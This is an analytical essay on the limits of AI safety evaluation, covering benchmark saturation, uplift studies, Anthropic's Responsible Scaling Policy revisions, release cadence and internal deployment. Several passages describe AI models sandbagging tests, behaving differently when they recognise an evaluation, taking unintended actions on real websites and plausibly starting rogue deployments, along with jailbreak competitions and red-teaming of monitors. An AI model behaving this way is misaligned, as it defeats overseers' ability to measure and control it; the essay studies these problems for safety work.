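| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 | $640,000–1.1 million |
| 200 hours | 20,000 | $1 million | $4–7 million |
| 4,000 hours | 400,000 | $20 million | $80–140 million |

The bottom row shows the length evaluators would need today for a test that takes a year to build and lasts another year. All these figures exclude the work of writing the tasks, checking the scoring and running the models.

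They also assume that everybody succeeds. METR bases a task's length on successful attempts, so when someone fails, it has to pay for that attempt and then find someone else to try the task. Failures also affect the results, since models' horizons rose by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler took the failed human attempts into account. Two people per task is also a small sample, given how much skilled people differ in speed.

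A shortage of qualified people may be a tighter limit than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post that criticises METR's wide intervals, argues that a 16-hour task is in effect two eight-hour tasks joined together, and that fewer and fewer people can finish the longest tasks. METR tries to avoid such combined tasks by using only those that are hard to split into independent pieces. This improves the tasks but makes them harder to write and to staff.

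The table allows a rough check on Esposito and Zhang's assumption about rising costs. Going from 32-hour to 200-hour tasks makes the timing more than six times as expensive. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longer tasks keep pace for about nine and a half months. Each further doubling in length costs twice as much as the one before and adds the same 3.6 months. Evaluators who keep timing people would therefore need about ten times as much money each year to keep up, even if experts never became scarcer or raised their rates.

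Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the lengths or grading difficulty differently. Both options save money but reduce precision, which the new tasks were supposed to improve.

Spending more to build longer tasks does not guarantee that a benchmark will last. MirrorCode, Epoch AI's suite of long programming projects, was partly saturated before its builders finished it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* nevertheless expresses hope that very long software projects still leave models room to improve. Computing power is the obstacle for tests of AI research. A realistic project may need many expensive chips, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes providing them for a benchmark as expensive at some scales and impractical at others.

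### What a full score still tells an assessor

Saturation is sometimes informative. If models reach the top of a sound test, they can do the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is a real finding. It is enough to act on when the test was set at a known danger level, as with the 1,000-hour project.

The test can still show that models have the ability, but the next developer can no longer use it to argue that its model is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* goes further and questions whether an upper bound can always be found. If AI systems keep improving, a correct measurement will at some point show that they are disruptive or dangerous, and no harder benchmark will restore the reassurance. This seems right, but a harder benchmark would still be useful. A perfect score on an easy test doesn't show whether the model is slightly or vastly better than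 the test can measure, and the two cases could call for very different safeguards.

In Epoch AI's recorded discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one participant calls the present a golden age of benchmarking. Older models could do so little that there was not much to learn about them. Benchmarks may now answer a smaller share of people's questions about AI yet provide more information in total. That is a fair defence of benchmarks for research. It is weaker for an official deciding on one model's release, because the decision may depend on a question that benchmarks leave unanswered.

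### Reading the transcripts

Besides a score, a benchmark produces a transcript of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use. Two models that both answer correctly may reach the answer in noticeably different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tested whether those differences show which model is more capable.

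The researchers recreated saturation using past results. For each half-year, they took eight new models and seven or eight models from the previous half-year whose capabilities they already knew. They kept only the questions that the three best older models had all answered correctly, and only the transcripts of correct answers, so scores could not distinguish the models. An AI judge then compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions they had set aside.

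The predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 were much more accurate than assuming that every new model was as capable as the average older one. The average squared error was 0.26 instead of 1.37, which means a typical miss of about half a unit instead of 1.2 on the study's scale of ability. Three other methods, including having the judge mark one transcript at a time, were not reliably more accurate than that assumption.

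The gains were clearest in programming and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, where the tests covered a longer series of past half-years, the method did no better than the guess in four of ten tests. Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The judge underrated them in mathematics by two to three units, a much larger error than usual. An assessor would most want a warning when a new kind of model improves suddenly, and in this case the method would have falsely reassured them.

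Full transcripts can also be hard to get, because companies often hide their models' reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, the method's error more than tripled in programming, cybersecurity and science. The method still beat the guess for all six closed models the researchers tried on programming tasks.

The method also needs older models of known capability for comparison, and that capability has to be measured with tests that are still hard enough. If every test in a field saturated, assessors would have to calibrate each generation of models against estimates for the previous one, and the errors could build up. Transcripts can probably substitute for a harder test for the half a year it takes someone to build one, but it is much less clear that they could replace it altogether.

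### Real projects as tests

Evaluators can also replace fixed sets of tasks with open-world evaluations, in which they give a model a large project under roughly ordinary working conditions and study what it produces. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, work that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Because these projects were very well specified, they show how far models can get under good conditions but are weaker evidence of performance under typical ones.

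Models do less well on tests of ordinary work, and even the best still fail some of them. No model met the employee standard on the Epoch AI tasks that Hong set. METR's November suite also includes work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

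Marking such work usually takes a person who understands it, and different people may mark it differently. A one-off project is also hard to repeat on the next model, especially once accounts of the first attempt are public and may end up in training data.

Models may also improve with practice after release. Epoch AI points out that if they do, testing before release cannot bound what they can do. Its EBR-bench tests for such improvement by having models play a long board game repeatedly. They play reasonably well from the start but have so far shown little sign of improving. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a single game.

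Tests on real projects also can't rule out much when there are only a few of them. If a model attempts ten projects and fails them all, its true success rate on similar projects could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% would take a hundred failures in a row, and someone would have to set up and mark each project.

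## Why test results do not settle how dangerous a model is

A score shows how a model did on a set of tasks. Risk also depends on who uses the model and for what, so an assessor needs several more estimates to get from one to the other. For deliberate misuse, the rough sum is

extra successes = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cause a certain kind of harm, one in a thousand succeeds with ordinary tools, and a model doubles their chances. The model then adds one successful attack a year, or one every ten years if safeguards keep it from helping nine in ten of those people. Testing the model cannot show how many people would try to cause the harm. A benchmark score is evidence only about the chance of success with the model, and that evidence is indirect because the person does part of the work.

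Developers avoid most of this by setting a capability threshold and asking only whether a model has reached it. If the test is the dangerous task itself, one clear success shows that it has. A failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with another prompt, better tools or more time. To rule out a danger, developers would have to show that the model lacks the ability however anyone might use it.

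Evaluators can rarely test the dangerous task itself (they won't have a model make a biological weapon, for example), so they use substitutes, and success on a substitute can also mislead. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has models fix faults in real software and uses automated tests to check the repairs. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. So an assessor can't treat passing a test as proof of danger unless the test is at least as hard as the real task.

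### The ruling-out argument

When a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the argument usually goes like this:

1. The test tasks are easier than the dangerous project, so any model that could carry out the project could also do the tasks.
2. The model failed the tasks.
3. The testers got the model to perform at full strength.
4. Therefore the model cannot carry out the project.

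The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the premises are easy to defend for a weak model. A model that gets textbook virology wrong will not guide anyone through growing a virus, however it is prompted.

Premise 2 is the first to become false as models improve, because tests saturate. Evaluators then write harder tasks, which makes premise 1 harder to defend. A useful task has to be hard enough for the model to fail but still easier than the dangerous project. The range of such tasks narrows as models approach the dangerous level and disappears once they reach it.

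Premise 1 also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people, which is only roughly true, as GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length showed. A model might fail a step that experts consider basic but succeed at one they consider advanced, and a trained technician could do the basic step without the model's help.

Premise 3 is weaker for more capable models because they can be used in more ways. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), people may get more out of a model by practising with it, connecting it to tools, paying for more computing power per answer or training it further for their purpose. An evaluator with a fixed budget can try only a few of these combinations. The choice of setup matters a good deal even when nobody intends misuse, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Vaccaro and colleagues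 also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

An invented example shows how much these weaknesses reduce what an assessor can learn from a test. Suppose that before any testing the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The table gives the assessor's revised estimate after the model fails or passes each of three tests.

| Test | Chance a dangerous model passes | Chance a harmless model passes | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
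|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made test at full strength | 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| Same test, model below full strength | 60% | 10% | 4.7% | 40% |
| Easy test | 99% | 90% | 1.1% | 11% |

If a model fails the first test, the assessor has good reason to be reassured. When testers don't draw out the model's full abilities, the danger that remains after a fail is almost eight times as high. Failing the easy test would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails it, and a pass moves the estimate by one point.

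### Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a safety framework that tied capability thresholds to increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic specified levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time its models reached those levels.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026, it conceded that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to one, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, because the science of evaluation is too immature to provide "dispositive answers". Its main example is biology, where its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk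 is low, but passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high either.

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, largely because such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before the studies end. This delay is a bigger problem when a trial finds no dangerous help, because that result covers only the models people used in the trial. A finding that a model does give dangerous help remains useful, because its successors presumably give such help too.

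The old policy had another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had used automated tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top score on them, so they could no longer rule it out. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met the threshold, and they said no.

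The survey had some value because the respondents knew the job and could judge things that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether the model notices that a project isn't making progress. But they were judging their employer's product, on a question where a yes would have committed the employer to expensive measures. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of its researchers could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range but would still measure opinion.

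Version 3 replaces this threshold with a higher one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that to reach it, a model has to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has also dropped the promise it made under the old threshold to present an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold may be harder to test for, since someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without the model.

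### What version 3 changed, and why

The biggest change in version 3 is that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause development if it cannot keep risks acceptably low. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has moved its most demanding future security standard into the recommendations. In return, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall level of risk, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

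Ambiguous test results are only one of Anthropic's reasons for the revision. It also cites a political climate that has turned against regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company may be unable to put in place alone. Perfect tests would have removed only the first reason. A test that clearly showed a model crossing a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment, so better measurement might have made the revision happen sooner.

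Williams and Freund report a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive matters when test results are ambiguous, because the company then has to make a judgement call in which one answer is far more expensive than the other. It would hardly matter if the results were decisive, since they would be plain to everyone. The same problem would affect any law that attached strict duties to a threshold and left the developer to decide whether its model had reached it.

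Dropping the costly consequence makes it easier for a company to be candid. This is partly why Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the revision, came to accept it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. A company also still has some reason to hide a crossed threshold, because its customers and investors would prefer not to hear about it.

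### Measuring how much a model helps people

An uplift study gets closer to the quantity that matters for misuse. It is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it, or with one model than with another. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference. The recommended study design has one group work with the model and another with only ordinary tools such as web search, and also has the model attempt the task alone. Testing the model alone shows whether people are contributing anything or just passing on its answers. This makes sense for computer work, but a model without a robot can't do much at a laboratory bench.

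When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model makes a new group of people dangerous. In a small study, one lucky success with the model could also make the ratio infinite, so the number of people who tried matters.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet, on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the whole process, compared with about five without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though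 a difference of that size could still be chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This result does not show that the models were safe. With four successes against five, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates on the whole process runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which is good evidence against a fivefold increase but poor evidence against a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the baseline success rate is 6.6%, that takes a little over 50 people in each group for a fivefold increase, but about 530 for a doubling. Whether a doubling is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much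 damage each success would do, neither of which the trial could measure.

Its result is also specific to novices using models from mid-2025. Someone with a biology degree might have benefited more from the same models, or less because they needed less help. The models were already out of date when the results came out in February 2026.

These trials use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, so someone also has to show that results on the substitute predict results on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones, and accepting a substitute that explains, say, more than a quarter of the variation. The check is sensible, but that threshold is low for a decision about weapons, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check also can't include the dangerous task itself, so applying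 the results to that task is still a guess.

### When nobody will work without AI

Outside biology, uplift studies have the additional problem that people no longer want to be in the group without the model. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and could use AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. Surprisingly, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

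METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, but concluded in February that the new study was probably missing the most active users of AI, who may gain the most from it (METR, 2026). Many developers were reluctant to work without AI because they expected so much from it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruiting them harder. Their absence would lead the study to underestimate the gain from AI, and METR expects this bias to grow as models get better.

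In November, METR tried a study design in which every participant gets an AI model. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active work to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

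Every group in the pilot uses AI, so nobody has to give it up, and there is only one task, so participants can't pick jobs that suit their tools. But the design measures only the difference between one model and the next. To find the total effect, an assessor has to know how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI at all, which was hard to measure because people were reluctant to work without AI. The pilot's task is also one in which a computer can measure success exactly. Research more often involves deciding what to try, and the speed-up there could be quite different.

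This study is still closer than a staff survey to the evidence needed for a threshold about the speed of AI research. It is also quick for a study of its kind, since each participant works for only a day. Even so, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 before METR published the results for Fable 5.

To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in past studies. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. This could work well for minor updates, but it would fail once the benchmarks were saturated. Researchers would also have to assume that a benchmark point corresponds to as much uplift for new models as it did for old ones.

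### Models that recognise a test

Using test results to judge how dangerous a model is assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. It may lead a model to behave better than it would in real use, but it can also have the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which an agent on a long task comes across something like a warning or a restriction. All six models studied did worse in the tests.

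Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a bit worse than it looks. The error depends on how each model interprets the test's purpose, and it may change with the next model. These tests concern how agents choose to behave, so they don't show whether models also hide abilities, which would undermine premise 3 most directly.

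Making tests more realistic would help, but it can also make them more dangerous. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects website owners, but an agent being tested can no longer look things up or use online services as it would for a customer, so its results may understate what it can do.

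A sealed-off environment may also be easier for a model to recognise. In November, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. Containment weakens some tests more than others. A set of written biology questions works almost as well without the internet, but a test of whether an agent would misuse access to real systems may lose most of its value.

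### Acting without an answer

Developers don't need to be certain that a model is dangerous to take precautions, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might be dangerous. These level 3 protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says it introduced the protections without an unreasonable burden on its operations.

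This is largely right as an answer to the biology problem. If there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile as long as their downsides are less than a tenth of the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous. A classifier that guards against mass deaths easily meets that condition, even counting the questions from legitimate researchers that it blocks by mistake. Better tests might change the 10% to 3% or 30% without changing the decision.

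More drastic precautions are harder to justify on the same evidence. Protecting a model against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic quotes, and would probably require help from the national security community. A company that paused could lose its place among the leaders. For precautions this demanding, the difference between 3% and 30% may well determine whether they are justified. In version 3, Anthropic kept the level 3 protections and gave up the implied pause, which fits this pattern, although competition would have pushed it towards the same choices. Williams and Freund add that the pause had always been conditional, because a clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

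Persuading other companies to take precautions is also hard. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A company can protect its own model because it suspects a danger, but a rival that doesn't want to pay for safeguards can reasonably say that the same results prove nothing. Anyone looking for dangerous help could then use the rival's model.

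A developer that follows the precautionary rule adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger. If it can no longer rule out that danger for any new model, every later model gets the same safeguards regardless of its test results. This does little harm when the safeguards are classifiers that already exist. But the developer still has to decide when a model needs the next level of protection, and for that it would need a test that could distinguish models that have reached the next threshold from those that have not.

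## Releases that come faster than studies finish

Anthropic launched at least ten models for general use between 5 February and 9 November 2026. Its *Release notes* list eight of them, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announce the other two. The launches were 12 to 58 days apart, with a median gap of 24 days. Some of the ten were cheaper models rather than stronger ones. Without the two Sonnet models and Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as close to Fable 5 at half the price, seven launches remain, with a median gap of 45 days.

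OpenAI's version numbers give a rougher count of its releases. GPT-5.3-Codex was out by 20 February, when METR published a time horizon for it, and GPT-6.2 was out by 17 November. Versions 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.1 came in between, so the number changed about every 45 days. Google's models seem to arrive in batches. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, has reports on three Gemini 4 models dated 10, 12 and 18 November. An average gap for Google would mean little, especially as those may be the dates of the tests rather than the releases. Even without Google, an evaluator trying to cover all these launches would have had a new model to test about every two and a half weeks.

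### What evaluators can finish by release day

The quickest evidence comes from running tests that already exist. METR has a model attempt each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 attempts in all, which in theory takes a day. In practice the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so METR allows at least one to two weeks. METR published a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after launch, so it almost certainly had access to the model beforehand. Its figure for Opus 4.6 came 15 days after launch, and its figure for Opus 4.5 came 25 days after. Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April, still had no figure on 8 May, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 less than three weeks later.

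In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A few days would not be enough even for METR's standard run. Outsiders still test some models before release. METR (2025) did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as testers of Opus 5.5. But readers can't tell from a tester's name whether it had two days or two months, and therefore which studies it could have done.

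Studies that depend on human judgement take longer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published the review 29 days after the date on the version it had read. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.6 in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Bot Mutiny also mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents.

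The table puts these durations in order, with the release intervals among them.

| Event | Time | Can the evidence exist on release day? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing at OpenAI, as reported in 2025 | Days | Only quick checks |
| METR's existing tasks | 1 day in theory, at least 1–2 weeks in practice | Yes, with two weeks' early access |
| Exercise against OpenAI's monitoring | 3 weeks | Yes, with early access to the company's systems |
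| *Release: Anthropic's next model* | 24 days | |
| Outside review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 29 days | Only if the developer finishes its own report a month early |
| *Release: OpenAI's next version number* | About 45 days | |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | Rarely for one model, but possible for the company |
| Wet-lab uplift trial | About 8 months from start to results | Only for older models |
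| METR's next set of tasks | At least 9 months | Only if work began long before |

Short intervals between releases don't by themselves prevent long studies, because studies can overlap. Anthropic's launches came 31 days apart on average, so an 11-week study of each would mean two or three studies running at any time. At METR's team size, that would take about six people for one company. Anthropic would also have to hand over every model 11 weeks before launch, which is a harder condition to meet.

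The interval between releases determines how long a finding describes the newest model. Even if evaluators published a perfect study of an Anthropic model on the day it came out, the next launch would typically follow in only 24 days. As with the wet-lab trial, this matters mainly when the result is reassuring.

### Companies use models before they release them

Giving evaluators more time before release would not solve the problem if a model is already risky before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against the company's wishes while being used internally, and that even storing it creates a risk of theft. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

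Claude Mythos shows how long this period can be. Anthropic began using its first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Some outside organisations then got limited access, but the public got no model of that class until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with added safeguards. An evaluator with access from the first day would have had 15 weeks before that launch, enough for a study as long as METR's. Anthropic's staff would have been working with the model throughout.

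In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Brinton estimates the typical size of this lead. Brinton used a chart in METR's report on Anthropic that shows public and internal models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the best public model with the best internal one on each day from late February to late September. The internal models were about five points ahead on average, or between 4.5 and 5.4 depending on the details of the calculation. The higher figure accounts for the period in June when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

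How much progress five points represents depends on how fast the index rises. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an Anthropic estimate that growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 around the release of Opus 4.5. Five points is about four months of progress at the older rate and about two at the newer one. This is one person's reading of a chart for one company, so it doesn't cover OpenAI or Google. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide part of the gap.

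Safeguards inside a company may also be weaker than those on its products. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that internal safeguards are often missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. The agents could not yet have made such a deployment hard to shut down. A check on release day would come too late to prevent this kind of danger.

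*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that checks before release can increase risk. If a company uses a flawed model to do its AI research, the model may pass its flaws on to a more capable successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying public release doesn't prevent this, and it leaves outsiders knowing less about what the newest models can do. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

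This is persuasive for dangers that begin inside a company but much less so for misuse by customers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon normally gets access to a model when it is released, so release is a sensible time to check safeguards against such misuse. The essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces this misuse in the short term, though it describes the current risk of catastrophe as low. But a single date cannot work for checking both kinds of danger. Testing for longer before release gives better evidence about misuse by customers, but unless the company also waits to use the model, it prolongs the period in which only staff have it. Required delays before internal use would address this directly but would burden the company much more.

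### Tests that do keep up

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private and runs new models on them. Because the benchmarks exist before the model does, short gaps between releases don't prevent this testing. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November, contained 16 results.

Many of the reports cover only some of the tests, though. Of the 78 models, 54 have results for how well their safeguards resist requests for help with biological weapons, and only 20 have results for reward hacking, which here means cheating on ordinary tasks.

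The biology benchmark measures the chance that a single attack attempt gets past a model's safeguards. That chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, since a good attack may work repeatedly and a company may ban an account after a few failed attempts. The comparison is still useful to a developer, and Gray Swan had published it by early December. It does not show how much a successful attacker would learn from the model's answer. Uplift studies address that question, but they take longer.

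Studies can be fast without automation. From 16 to 27 November, Gray Swan ran a public competition to break the safeguards of 24 models. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The work fit into 12 days because many people can attack models in parallel. Adding people does not shorten the time a laboratory study needs for cells to grow.

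### When a new model can inherit old findings

A developer can also save time by arguing that an earlier study covers the new model. Anthropic argued in its pilot report on sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 that the assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about automated research, intended to cover Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

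Applying a stronger model's test results to a weaker one is sound when the results show that an ability is missing. If the stronger model cannot do something dangerous, the weaker one presumably can't either. Opus 4.7 came after Mythos Preview but scored lower on Anthropic's index, so findings about what Mythos Preview cannot do should mostly apply to Opus 4.7 too. There could be exceptions, because a model with a lower average score may still be better in one field.

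Any weakness in the old study also weakens the assessment of the new model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion, which rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. That conclusion would be no better supported if it were applied to a less capable model.

An old study can reassure us about a stronger model only if it left a margin, as the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues does. The developer's description of an update doesn't reliably show whether that margin is large enough. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as an upgrade, but it set a record on Epoch AI's index. A series of small updates can also use up the margin, even if none looks important. At 28.8 points a year, scores rise about 2.4 points in the 31 days that Anthropic averages between launches. After four such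 steps, the newest model is nearly ten points ahead of the one evaluators studied, about twice Brinton's gap between internal and public models. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that somebody studied in depth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly follows this rule. It commits Anthropic to a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and an analysis in a system card, the document it publishes with a model, is enough for later models to be compared with that one. A series of brief analyses could therefore replace a deep one.

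Findings about safeguards and behaviour transfer less well. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A test of what the model knows covers both, while a test of Fable's safeguards is weak evidence about Mythos. Behaviour can also change with any further training, often because the developer wants it to. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, so results for Opus 5 would be misleading in that respect. An update could as easily make behaviour worse. But evaluators can retest most safeguards and behaviours quickly.

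### Reporting every few months

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

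This schedule suits slow studies much better. An 11-week assessment fits within it, and evaluators can look at things that don't change with every launch, such as how a company monitors its agents. METR announced in November 2025 that it would periodically assess each company as a whole instead of focusing on single models. A company on a fixed schedule also can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model in-house, provided it judges that model's risks honestly.

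A periodic report often arrives after the decision to release. Suppose Anthropic launches a model the day after a report's cut-off date. That report can appear 30 days later and need not cover the model. The next report can come six months after that, so the first full report on the model could appear seven months after its launch. At this year's rate, Anthropic would have launched about seven more models by then. The separate analyses are meant to fill the gap for much stronger models, but they need not be as thorough as a full report.

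Outside review adds to the delay. The policy sets a target of 30 days for reviewers to comment, and requires a review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July cut-off for models covered in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the report covered was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

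A report meant to last until the next one also has to cover models that don't exist yet. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon roughly triples in six months. The assessor has to leave room for that growth, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months. In its report on the four companies, METR expected agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to increase substantially in the coming months, and tentatively planned the next assessment for late 2026.

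Publishing every three months instead of six would mean predicting less growth in each report, but an 11-week study would then leave about two weeks for everything else. Developers could keep the longer schedule and use fast tests on each new model to decide when to publish the next report early. They would have to choose in advance which scores trigger an early report, and the tests would need enough unsolved hard tasks to show a jump in capability.

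## Evaluators' money, staff and access

Some of the delays come from a shortage of people and access. METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so more money would presumably pay for the same study at other companies, if they agreed. Money may not help evaluators find out whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, because there is no accepted method for checking this.

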